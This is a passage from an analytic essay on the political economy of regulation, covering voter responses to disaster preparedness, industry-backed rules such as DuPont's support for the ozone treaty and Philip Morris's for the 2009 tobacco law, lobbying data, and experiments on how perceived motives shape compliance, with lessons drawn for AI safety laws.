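Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that voters fail to reward preparedness because they are impatient or can't see what it does, though they tested only parts of this explanation. Voters didn't reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem wasn't simply that a later president got the credit. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Larger projects, which voters should notice more easily, won no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had heard of the projects.

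Whether people received money personally did make a difference. Clearing debris after a storm is visible and quick, yet the estimated effect of that kind of relief on votes is close to zero, though with a wide range. The government paid only 0.4% of preparedness money to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that was paid to them directly.

The hygiene campaigns that followed women's suffrage were preventive, and politicians funded them to win votes, so electoral motives do not favour only cures. But the danger was familiar because so many families had lost a child. The service also came to people's doors, and women's organisations were demanding it. Elections seem to produce prevention more readily when a harm is common, the help is personal and an organised group will notice if it stops. With so few studies, from different countries and periods,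 it is hard to say which of these conditions matters most.

Some voters support protection against rare disasters, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, where residents would gain little directly. Experts had warned about California's levees before the hurricane, with little effect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairs to levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but such a large drop probably reflects a real loss of interest.

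A disaster can also lead to too much visible prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggested that airport security after the September 2001 attacks may be an example, because passengers see it every time they fly.

Officials may be able to make prevention visible without waiting for a disaster. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treated this as only suggestive, because the agency had chosen the communities, which may have differed from others in other ways.

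More recent survey research also points to information. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarised a study which found that lack of information, or mistaken beliefs about the advantages of preparedness over relief, explained voters' opposition better than a lack of personal experience with disasters did. A survey measures what people say they support, though, and a voter who favours flood barriers may still choose a president for other reasons.

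### How far this carries to AI rules

Laws that protect children from harmful chatbots resemble the hygiene campaigns in some ways. Parents can read a conversation on a child's phone, bereaved families can testify to a legislature, and harm can become public well within one term of office. So a politician who wants votes has a reason to act, and parents' groups can watch what she does afterwards.

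It is easier to see that chatbots can harm teenagers than to see whether a law has reduced that harm. Legislators in the 1920s could fund advice already backed by good science, such as boiling milk to kill bacteria, which works whatever a politician's reasons for recommending it. There is no equally well-tested way to make a chatbot safe for a lonely teenager. The suffrage evidence gives some reason to expect vote-seeking to produce laws on chatbot safety, but less reason to expect those laws to work.

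Rules against rare catastrophes look more like levees. If safety tests stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, nobody receives a cheque and nobody can point to the people who would have died. In one respect the incentive is even weaker than for levees, because natural disasters regularly remind voters of the risk. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had at least one natural event causing $50,000 or more in damage during the three years before the election. Researchers could also use past damage to estimate what a dollar of preparedness saves, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes for estimating the value of a dollar spent on audits.

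An AI disaster that killed many people would probably make voters demand prevention, as Katrina did in California. The New Orleans surveys suggest this demand might fade within a few years, which would matter most for a law that needs new funding every year.

The Brazilian results are more relevant to enforcement than to whether legislators pass a law. They support publishing audits before elections and reporting the findings on channels that voters follow. However, most people recognise a mayor's theft as wrong once they hear of it, whereas a governor's failure to inspect an AI developer isn't visible, and she can say that the money was better spent elsewhere.

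Researchers could eventually test these predictions directly by comparing how governors who can and cannot run again enforce the same kind of AI law. Under the agency model, enforcement should differ more for rules on chatbots and children, where voters may notice lax enforcement, than for rules on catastrophic risk, where they probably won't. An early study could easily miss a real difference because it would have only a few states and a few years of records to compare.

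## Histories of rules backed by the industries they governed

AI regulation is too new to have a record spanning decades, but regulation of older industries has one. The chemical company DuPont supported a treaty that phased out one of its own products. American coal producers supported a pollution rule for the power plants that bought their coal, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported federal regulation of cigarettes. In each case, the questions are who gained, what they changed in the text, what the rule achieved, and what would probably have happened without their support. The last is the hardest to answer, and the answers below are partly guesswork.

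### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also urged Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence, and a spokesman warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

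*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont went from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them. The aerosol market collapsed first, as Johnson Wax and other consumer companies gave up CFC sprays from 1975 and federal agencies then proposed to end all nonessential use in aerosols. European governments rejected this approach, so American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market and were left with excess factories. CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for over a decade. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses in 1980, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to resist. It also stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available.

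In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists disagreed about its cause, but public concern returned. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modelling the effects of rising CFC production, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. One of the two scientists and the head of the industry alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September DuPont endorsed international limits.

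By then CFCs earned little, and the company expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Making the substitutes required hundreds of millions of dollars and advanced chemical engineering, so few firms could compete. Customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs, but the higher price was unlikely to provoke much resistance. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, for example, the substitute would add $8 to $18, or less than 4% of the refrigerator's price. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, limits on supply would also raise the price of the CFCs still on sale.

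DuPont's interests are easier to see in the pace and scope of the limits on CFCs than in the decision to have them. The EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. It supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by the end of the century, as an alternative to faster American rules. It also wanted assurances that no provision would favour its European competitors. When governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, developing countries wanted access to the technology for making substitutes. The agreement promised to help them get it but did not force companies to license it, which protected DuPont and the other large producers.

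Governments later went further than DuPont wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less damaging group of substitutes with which DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of demand. DuPont also lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning.

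### What the treaty achieved

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, helps run the official scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third from its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

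WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Weather can make the hole unusually large or small in any year, so the long decline in ozone-depleting substances is better evidence that the treaty works.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes, contain no chlorine but warm the climate, a drawback of the treaty that its makers gave less attention to. DuPont later backed a phase-out of HFCs too, according to the MIT Sloan article.

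Without DuPont's support, the United States might well have passed stricter rules of its own, but those could have protected the ozone layer less than a weaker treaty. If American factories made 30% of the world's CFCs, an 85% cut in their production, the size EPA officials were calling for, would have removed about 26% of world production, and less if foreign factories expanded to fill the gap. A treaty halving production everywhere would have removed 50%. DuPont's support therefore probably helped most by making a worldwide agreement easier to reach. It also weakened a common objection to stricter limits, since the largest producer now accepted that industry could develop substitutes within about five years.

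### Profit, science and diplomacy

Diplomats attributed the treaty to a new environmental awareness, while the companies said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe thought both explanations were too simple, and that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

The timing suggests that the ozone hole and the threat of American rules, both new, helped change DuPont's mind in 1986. The prospect of selling expensive substitutes can't by itself explain the change. DuPont scientists had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, all of which would have cost more than CFCs at any time, yet the company fought the EPA's proposal in 1980. Expiring patents are an even weaker explanation. Some observers suspected that DuPont gave up CFCs for that reason, but Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the patents'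 expiry to the 1940s.

Science alone doesn't explain the change either. DuPont backed limits a year before measurements from aircraft tied chlorine to the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during that week. That may be true, but according to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company had decided two years earlier that its future depended on substitutes.

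Other explanations stress the fear of lawsuits over skin cancer. This would also be a self-interested motive, but it depends on the science, since a company has more to fear from a court as the evidence of harm grows. Each new finding also made it more embarrassing for DuPont to break its early promise to stop production. Self-interest and evidence are hard to separate in this case because better evidence changed what was in the company's interest.

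Maxwell and Briscoe also credited Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who became DuPont's chief executive in 1974 and preferred working with regulators to fighting them. Smith found that management was consistent through most of the phases she divided the story into, and concluded that changes in management could not explain the shifts in strategy. The two findings are compatible, because Shapiro's approach may have made the company quick to respond while outside events determined when it did.

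DuPont's behaviour over HCFCs is the best indication of its motives, because its sales of them conflicted with faster protection of the ozone layer. In 1990 it opposed a ban on HCFCs, arguing that customers without them would use CFCs for longer. The argument had some merit, but it also protected DuPont's investment. A year later the company accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs.

### Scrubbers and high-sulphur coal

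Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms lungs and causes acid rain. A power company can reduce these emissions by buying low-sulphur coal, much of which comes from the western United States, or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. Early federal rules limited how much a new plant could emit for each unit of heat and let the company choose its method. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act also required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release. In effect, every new coal plant needed a scrubber, even if its coal was clean enough to meet the old limit.

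Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler told the history of this rule in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). The coalition behind the rule was a clear case of bootleggers and Baptists. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the East and Midwest and their miners gained because power companies had less reason to switch to western coal. Environmental groups supported scrubbers because they wanted new plants to use the best available technology.

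The percentage rule could raise costs without cleaning the air. In an invented example, a plant's local coal would release 60 tons of sulphur dioxide a day if untreated, and western coal would release 10. Shipping in western coal costs an extra $15 million a year, and a scrubber that removes 80% of the gas costs $40 million.

| Rule | Cheapest way to comply | Extra cost a year | Emissions a day |
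|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 tons a day | Western coal, no scrubber | $15 million | 10 tons |
| At most 12 tons a day, and remove 80% | Local coal with a scrubber | $40 million | 12 tons |

Once the company has to buy the scrubber anyway, western coal only adds to its costs. The second rule costs $25 million more and leaves the air slightly dirtier. At a plant near a western mine, though, adding a scrubber would cut emissions from 10 tons to 2, so the percentage rule had some environmental value, but at a high cost. When the EPA wrote the detailed standard, it accepted a lower percentage for cleaner coal, which reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

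Ackerman and Hassler also warned about old plants, which the rule did not cover. Making new plants more expensive gives a power company a reason to keep old ones running. If the company in the example already had an old plant burning local coal without a scrubber, each year's delay in replacing it would mean another year of emissions at 60 tons a day.

The coal producers' support probably affected the form of the sulphur dioxide limit on new plants more than whether there was one. A limit was already in force, and environmental groups wanted a stricter law regardless. Without the producers, Congress might have tightened the limit and let plants choose how to meet it. By the standard used here, the percentage requirement was probably worse than that alternative, even if it was better than no rule.

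Congress took the more flexible approach in 1990, when it created a trading programme for sulphur dioxide. The government capped total emissions from power plants and issued tradable allowances. Each company could install a scrubber, change its coal or buy allowances from another company. Emissions fell faster than the programme required and at a lower cost than most forecasts. Much of the reduction came from the use of low-sulphur coal.

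The comparison favours trading, but it is imperfect. Cheaper rail freight had made western coal more attractive by then, so companies would have saved some of the money under any rule that let them switch to it. The programme also covered old plants, where emissions were easier to reduce. Coal producers still had some influence, too. The 1990 law gave extra allowances to some plants that installed scrubbers.

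### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over how companies make and market tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the market leader, was the act's most vocal supporter in the industry. According to ProMarket, the smaller manufacturers R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it most strongly. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". All cigarette companies had to follow the new rules on testing, reporting and advertising, but Philip Morris could spread the cost over more sales. Limits on advertising also protect famous brands, because new brands have fewer ways to become known.

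Market share was probably not Philip Morris's only reason for supporting the law. In a 2005 article based on the company's internal documents, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone concluded that it wanted to repair a public image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It also hoped that regulation would make it look like a responsible seller of a risky product and improve its position in lawsuits. These motives would have given the company a reason to support the law even if its rivals had faced no extra burden.

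Several provisions suited existing cigarette makers. The FDA may not ban cigarettes outright or require companies to remove all the nicotine. New products need its permission, but cigarettes on sale before a cut-off date in 2007 could stay on the market without it. The law also banned fruit and candy flavours in cigarettes while exempting menthol, the most popular flavour by far. Philip Morris, the law's main corporate supporter, was not clearly responsible for all of these provisions. The menthol exemption helped Lorillard, which opposed the law and owned Newport, the best-selling menthol brand, at least as much as it helped Philip Morris.

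The law's record since 2009 is mixed. It ended the sale of candy-flavoured cigarettes and the use of labels such as "light", which had led some smokers to think that cigarettes with those labels were safer. It also gave the FDA a way to keep new products off the market. But lawsuits delayed the law's large picture warnings for more than a decade, and the government withdrew the FDA's proposed ban on menthol cigarettes. Fewer Americans smoke than in 2009, but this is weak evidence that the law reduced smoking, because smoking had already been declining for decades, and taxes, local bans on indoor smoking and electronic cigarettes also affected the trend.

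In 1998 a broader tobacco bill, which would have raised cigarette prices sharply, failed in the Senate after the large manufacturers, including Philip Morris, campaigned against it. This suggests that a united industry could block a law. But by 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and that year's bill passed by wide margins. It might have passed even without Philip Morris's support, perhaps with a stronger provision on menthol or nicotine. The company's support probably mattered more in the preceding years, when it helped make federal regulation of cigarettes politically acceptable.

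### Which companies ask for stricter rules

Large companies that welcome regulation attract attention because they seem unusual. American lobbying records offer a way to check whether they are, since lobbyists must report the issues they worked on. In a 2024 draft of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger matched reports from 1999 to 2020 with the accounts of publicly traded companies. They kept 127,850 reports that touched on regulation, then read 3,086 of them themselves and sorted them by whether the company wanted stricter rules, wanted looser ones, or left its position unclear. A report containing the word "support" could still come from a company that wanted looser rules, such as one that supported a resolution to overturn an EPA finding on greenhouse gases.

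Of the 1,821 hand-sorted reports with a clear position, 79% favoured stricter regulation. An algorithm trained on these reports identified a clear position in about 34,000 reports from the full set and classified 97% of those as favouring stricter regulation.

Neither percentage shows how often companies support regulation. Nearly three-quarters of the reports had no clear position, and companies have good reasons to announce their support for popular rules and keep quiet about rules they oppose. ExxonMobil favoured stricter regulation in every report where its position was clear, which is probably not a full account of an oil company's lobbying. The algorithm's error rate is also a concern, because the better of two versions misclassified 14% of test reports, several times the 3% of companies' positions that it classed as opposition.

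"Regulation" was also a broad category, which included intellectual property protection and remedies against unfair imports. A film studio that wants stronger copyright and a steelmaker that wants duties on foreign steel could both count as supporters of stricter rules, though neither rule would make anybody safer.

The study is more useful for comparing companies, since an error that affects large and small companies equally won't create a difference between them. In Macedoni and Weinberger's theory, a version of raising rivals' costs, the largest companies favour rules that impose a fixed cost, such as a testing laboratory. A rule that adds the same cost to every unit sold, such as a cigarette tax, gives them no advantage, so the theory predicts that companies of every size will oppose it. Philip Morris fit this pattern when it fought the price increase in 1998 and supported federal oversight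 in 2009.

In the revised version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) used a new classification of more than 20,000 reports and again found that larger companies were more likely to favour stricter rules. According to their summary in ProMarket, a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 25th, holding physical capital constant. The link was stronger in concentrated industries, where a leading firm gains more from a competitor's exit. They also tested whether large firms were instead trying to shape the rules, advertise their quality or improve their reputations, but the link remained after they accounted for lobbying expenditure, research spending and ratings of social responsibility.

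The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 2024 draft's preferred estimates, doubling a company's sales went with an increase of only about a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of supporting stricter rules. That is tiny next to 12 points, even though the gap between companies at the 25th and 75th percentiles is much wider than a doubling. The drafts differ in how they classify reports and whether they hold capital constant, so their numbers shouldn't be combined, but such a large change suggests that the result is sensitive to these choices. The share of supportive reports may also have changed. The investment writer Joachim Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, put it at about two-thirds.

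Companies with a lot of specialised equipment or debt were more likely to oppose stricter rules, probably because adapting would cost them more. The ProMarket article gives a chemical plant as an example, so DuPont looks like an exception, but its CFC plants earned so little that it had less to lose by giving them up. AI developers are hard to place on this scale because their models are easier to alter than a factory, but many developers also depend on expensive data centres.

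### What case histories leave out

These three cases became well known partly because the coalitions were surprising and the results dramatic, and relying on famous cases can greatly distort estimates of how often company-backed rules succeed. Suppose companies back 100 rules and 30 of them help the public. If historians write about half of the helpful rules and a tenth of the others, readers will see 15 successes and 7 failures, and may conclude that about two-thirds of such rules work. A writer who prefers scandals could create the opposite impression. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, listed Philip Morris and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, as businesses that wanted more regulation, but a list like that doesn't show the success rate either.

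Rules that failed to pass are mostly missing as well. If a company's support usually achieves nothing, the evidence is in bills that hardly anyone remembers. The lobbying data reduce this problem because they include companies whose lobbying failed, but they record what companies wanted, not the effects of the rules.

No one can test how the Montreal Protocol would have turned out if DuPont had opposed it in 1987, or whether the tobacco law would have passed without Philip Morris, though comparisons within a case can help a little. Under the Protocol, for example, the United States gave up CFCs faster than methyl bromide, a pesticide whose users fought for exemptions and had no single cheap replacement. That fits the view that good substitutes and willing producers sped up the end of CFCs, but farmers and refrigerator manufacturers differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

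In all three cases, the backers' interests are easier to see in the design of the rule than in its outcome. DuPont got worldwide limits that also applied to its competitors, coal producers got a scrubber requirement, and Philip Morris got fixed costs and advertising restrictions instead of a steep price increase. Yet the ozone treaty worked very well, the scrubber rule cleaned the air at a needlessly high cost, and the tobacco law's effect is still unclear. The treaty had two advantages that had little to do with DuPont's reasons for supporting it. Industry could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost, and governments kept tightening the limits as the evidence improved, even when DuPont objected.

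## Experiments on how people respond to a rule-maker's motive

DuPont's treaty, the scrubber rule and the tobacco law differed in far more than their backers' motives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of motive. In an experiment, researchers can keep a rule or a good deed the same, change who gains from it, and see whether people respond differently. Some experiments measure whether people approve of an act, a policy or the person behind it, and others measure whether people comply with a rule. For an AI law, voters' approval affects whether it passes and lasts, and developers' compliance affects whether it makes anyone safer.

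### Good deeds done for gain

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, ran four online experiments on how people judge someone who does good and also profits. In the first, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, the shelter group rated him 4.75 and the coffee shop group 5.62. A third group read both stories, rated him about equally moral in each, and judged his work at the shelter more beneficial. So people who could compare the two cases mostly didn't judge him more harshly for mixing charity with self-interest.

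In the second experiment, 93 people made hypothetical choices between two fundraisers. One charged a flat $10,000, and the other took 5% of the money he raised but usually raised more. Participants who imagined running a charity were willing to forgo about $173,000 on average to avoid hiring the second fundraiser. Those who imagined running a corporation that needed money from investors would forgo only about $59,000. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that distaste for a motive can lead people to give up benefits.

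Newman and Cain thought people compare a man who gives to charity for selfish reasons with someone who gives selflessly, but don't think of charity at all when a man is merely selfish. To test this, they told 145 people about a business owner who wanted more customers and either gave millions to charity or spent the same money on advertising. They also reminded some participants that he could have done the other thing. The table shows the participants' average ratings of him out of nine.

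| | He gave to charity | He bought advertising |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| Reminder of the alternative | 6.53 | 5.49 |

The fourth experiment used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half of its profits from certain products to fight disease. People who read only about the donation rated the company's morality at 7.12, while those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93. The rating rose to 6.91 if they then read that Gap didn't have to donate anything. People who read nothing about the campaign gave a rating of 5.86, so the tainted donation was no worse than no donation on this measure. But people who read about the tainted donation liked the company less than those who read nothing about the campaign (5.16 against 5.74). Newman called the effect "pretty malleable" in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts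 Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*.

A voter who dislikes a developer's support for an audit law may likewise be comparing it with the support of an imaginary selfless developer, when the useful comparison is with having no such law. But reminding her that the developer could have opposed the law would mislead her if the developer backed it only to avoid a stricter one.

These participants were also judging people and companies rather than rules. In the first experiment, they rated the volunteer as less moral when he worked at the shelter, but they did not rate his work as less beneficial. Similarly, a voter could think less of the developer and still want the law.

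### Politicians who want to be re-elected

Bøggild (2016), in *How Politicians' Reelection Efforts Can Reduce Public Trust*, dealt with policy more directly, arguing that people care about whether a decision-maker is impartial as well as whether they like the result. If so, a politician who wants votes has to give voters what they want without seeming to do it for their votes. According to the article's full title, efforts to win re-election can reduce trust, electoral support and approval of the policy itself.

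This is a problem for the political agency model, because voters who punish ambition weaken the incentive that makes an ambitious politician useful to them. In the earlier example, the governor enforced the audit law because neglect would gain her 4 but reduce her expected value from re-election by 5. Suppose voters now see her good conduct as mere ambition, so that even with a clean record she has only a 70% chance of re-election. Neglect then reduces that expected value by only 3.5, which is less than the 4 she gains, so she stops enforcing the law.

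Voters may also overestimate how selfish politicians are. In *Citizens as Complicits*, Bøggild, Aarøe and Petersen studied how citizens spread information about self-interested politicians. In Aarhus University's *Citizens themselves contribute to political mistrust*, Bøggild explained that people pass on negative stories disproportionately, and that those who hear them second or third hand trust the politicians less and support their decisions less. If so, a governor could lose support because voters think her motive is selfish, even when it is good.

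It is harder to say how large such effects are outside an experiment. In related research on rude behaviour by politicians, Bøggild and Jensen noted in *When politicians behave badly* (2025) that survey experiments had given contrasting results depending on their design.

### Fines that serve the person who sets them

Experiments on compliance usually involve small games played for money. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, paired 238 students at the University of Bonn for a single anonymous game. One player, the investor, could send up to 10 units of money to the other, the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the investor stated how much he wanted back. In one version, the trustee then decided how much to return. In the other, the investor could also commit to fining the trustee 4 units if she returned less than he asked.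 He did not receive the fine, but he gained from anything she returned to avoid it.

The first round of the experiment, with 69 pairs, gave these averages:

| Situation | Pairs | Share of the tripled money returned | Investor's final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 40.6% | 11.3 units |
| Fine available, but the investor declined to use it | 15 | 47.6% | 13.8 units |
| Investor threatened the fine | 30 | 30.3% | 9.2 units |

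The threat of a fine reduced trustees' repayments most when the investor asked for more than an equal split. Trustees then returned 22% with the threat and 60% without it. When the investor asked for an equal split or less, they returned 35% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that trustees objected more to the use of a fine for unfair gain than to the fine itself.

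Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, and those who did also sent less money, which might itself have annoyed trustees. When Fehr and Rockenbach allowed for the amount sent and the amount requested, the threat still reduced the return by about 4.6 units. Across all 45 pairs with a fine available, however, trustees returned an average of 8.2 units, compared with 7.8 where no fine existed. Having the power to fine did little harm overall because investors who had it and didn't use it earned extra goodwill.

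Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors the earlier results, and 34 of them still threatened the fine, so misjudging its effect doesn't fully explain why investors threatened it. An official who likes punishing people may likewise keep doing so after learning that it backfires.

### The same fine for someone else's benefit

*Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) came closer to testing identical rules with different motives. The experiment involved 883 people in the United Kingdom, recruited online and put in groups of three. Player B chose between a shared project, which paid everyone £8, and an exclusive one, which paid B and one other player £12 each but the third only £6. Before B chose, Player A decided whether to impose a fee that would take £2 from each player who received £12 if B chose the exclusive project.

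In the self-serving version, the exclusive project left out A, so A gained if the fee changed B's mind. In the other version, it left out C, and A would lose money both by changing B's mind and by having to pay the fee. In both versions, B would receive £8 from the shared project and £12 from the exclusive one, or £10 with the fee. The fee was therefore too small to change B's choice if B cared only about money.

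Each B said what they would do with and without the fee.

| Player B's choice | Fee serves A | Fee serves C |
|---|---|---|
| Shared project without the fee | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Shared project with the fee | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Switched to the shared project because of the fee | 14.1% | 20.9% |
| Switched away from it because of the fee | 13.4% | 4.1% |

The self-serving fee led about as many people to stop cooperating as to start, while the fee that protected C raised cooperation by 17 percentage points. But in both versions, roughly three-quarters of players made the same choice with or without the fee.

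People in the role of C, who had not yet learned their role, also rated how appropriate each choice was on a five-point scale. In the self-serving version, they rated the shared project 1.75 points above the exclusive one without a fee, but only 0.73 points above it with the fee. In the other version, the gap barely changed, from 1.44 to 1.38. The self-serving fee seems to have made B's selfishness look more acceptable. Nosenzo and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024 as *The motive matters*.

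The study has two weaknesses as a test of motive. First, cooperation with the fee in place differed by only 7.5 points between the versions, which could be chance with fewer than 150 Bs in each. Much of the contrast arises because cooperation without a fee was higher in the self-serving version, perhaps because players were rewarding A for restraint, as the Bonn trustees did. Second, B could hurt a self-serving A by choosing the exclusive project, while in the other version the same choice would have enriched A and hurt C, who had done nothing. Some players may have wanted revenge, rather than seeing the fee as a weaker moral message. Revenge is a plausible explanation, since Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, found that people retaliate against punishers because they attribute ulterior motives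 to them.

### When the enforcer keeps the money

A fine can also signal that someone did wrong. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, used a game in which one player sends another a message that may be a lie. When people knew the enforcer could make money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that the player had broken a norm. Punishment then had much less influence on behaviour.

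This conclusion is reasonable. In a similar game, Xiao and Tan (2014) found that most enforcers who could profit punished the sender whether or not the sender had lied. As an invented example, suppose half of all senders lie. If a neutral enforcer punishes 80% of liars and 10% of honest senders, the chance that a punished sender lied is 89%. If a profit-seeking enforcer punishes 90% of liars and 80% of honest senders, the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% for a sender picked at random.

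This could affect an AI company even if its executives feel no resentment. A fine for unsafe testing also hurts a developer's reputation if customers and recruits take it as proof that the developer was careless. If the agency keeps the fines it collects, customers and recruits have reason to doubt that a fine proves carelessness, so it does less damage to the developer's reputation. One remedy is to send the money to the general treasury, and another is to make the agency publish its reasons. When Xiao and Tan required enforcers to explain themselves, more enforcers punished only liars, and senders were more likely to accept the punishment as legitimate and to be honest.

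Most motives behind AI rules are something other than a wish to collect fines, and it isn't clear that they have the same effect. In a 2011 online exchange, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested to Xiao that a racist judge also gets something from sentencing unfairly. She agreed that such motives could interfere with the message of a punishment, but left open whether they would have the same effect as a financial motive.

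### A rule the group voted for

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman varied where a rule came from rather than who profited from it. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), students at Brown University played a game in groups of four. Each player earned more by being selfish, but everyone would have been better off if all had cooperated. The groups then voted on whether to fine players who were selfish towards a cooperative partner. The fine raised cooperation more when the group chose it by vote than when a computer imposed it.

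But groups that vote for such a rule probably contain more cooperative people. Suppose supporters of the rule cooperate 80% of the time under it and opponents 40%, whether the rule was voted in or imposed. If groups that pass it are three-quarters supporters, they will cooperate 70% of the time. Groups that have it imposed at random might be half supporters, and would cooperate 60% of the time. Voting would seem to raise cooperation by ten percentage points even though it had no effect on anyone.

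Dal Bó and his colleagues solved this by having everyone vote and then letting a computer decide at random whether the vote counted. If it didn't, the computer also chose at random whether to impose the rule. They could then compare supporters in groups that had chosen the rule with supporters in groups that had it imposed on them, and do the same for opponents. This comparison would remove the ten-point gap in the invented example. In the experiment, a gap remained, so the vote itself must have affected behaviour.

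Players who learned that the vote had passed also learned that most of their group wanted the rule, so they may have cooperated because they expected the others to, rather than because the vote made the rule feel fairer. In either case, the result applies to people who choose a rule for themselves. AI developers don't vote on state laws, so the closest parallel is probably a safety standard they adopt jointly.

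### From small games to AI companies

The students in these games were largely free to withhold cooperation. The Bonn trustees could keep up to 30 units and pay a fine of only 4. They would never meet the investor again and faced no inspections. A developer under an audit law may face large fines and years of dealings with the same agency, so it would lose much more by refusing to cooperate out of spite.

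Another invented example shows when the perceived motive could still matter. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by hiding a worrying test result from its auditor. If the public found out, the developer's staff and customers would disapprove. The developer would count that disapproval as a $4 million loss if they thought the rule was fair, and a $1 million loss if they thought it was made for selfish reasons. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

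| Expected fine | Cost of hiding the result if the rule seems fair | Cost if the rule seems selfish | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $7 million | $4 million | Hides it in both cases |
| $7 million | $11 million | $8 million | Hides it only if the rule seems selfish |
| $12 million | $16 million | $13 million | Reports it in both cases |

Nosenzo and colleagues deliberately made their fee too weak to determine people's choices by itself, the condition in which motives can have the most effect. A legislature that sets a high enough fine, and funds enough inspectors to make it credible, can reduce the effect of perceived motive on compliance with duties that inspectors can check.

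Some useful conduct by AI developers is hard to compel, such as searching for faults beyond the required tests or telling the regulator about a strange result at once instead of waiting to be certain. Developers often know more about their systems than officials do, so AI rules may depend on this goodwill more than a limit on truck weights does. But the experiments tested individuals spending small sums, not companies whose executives answer to boards and shareholders. They give a reason to look for an effect of motive on voluntary reporting, but no estimate of its size.

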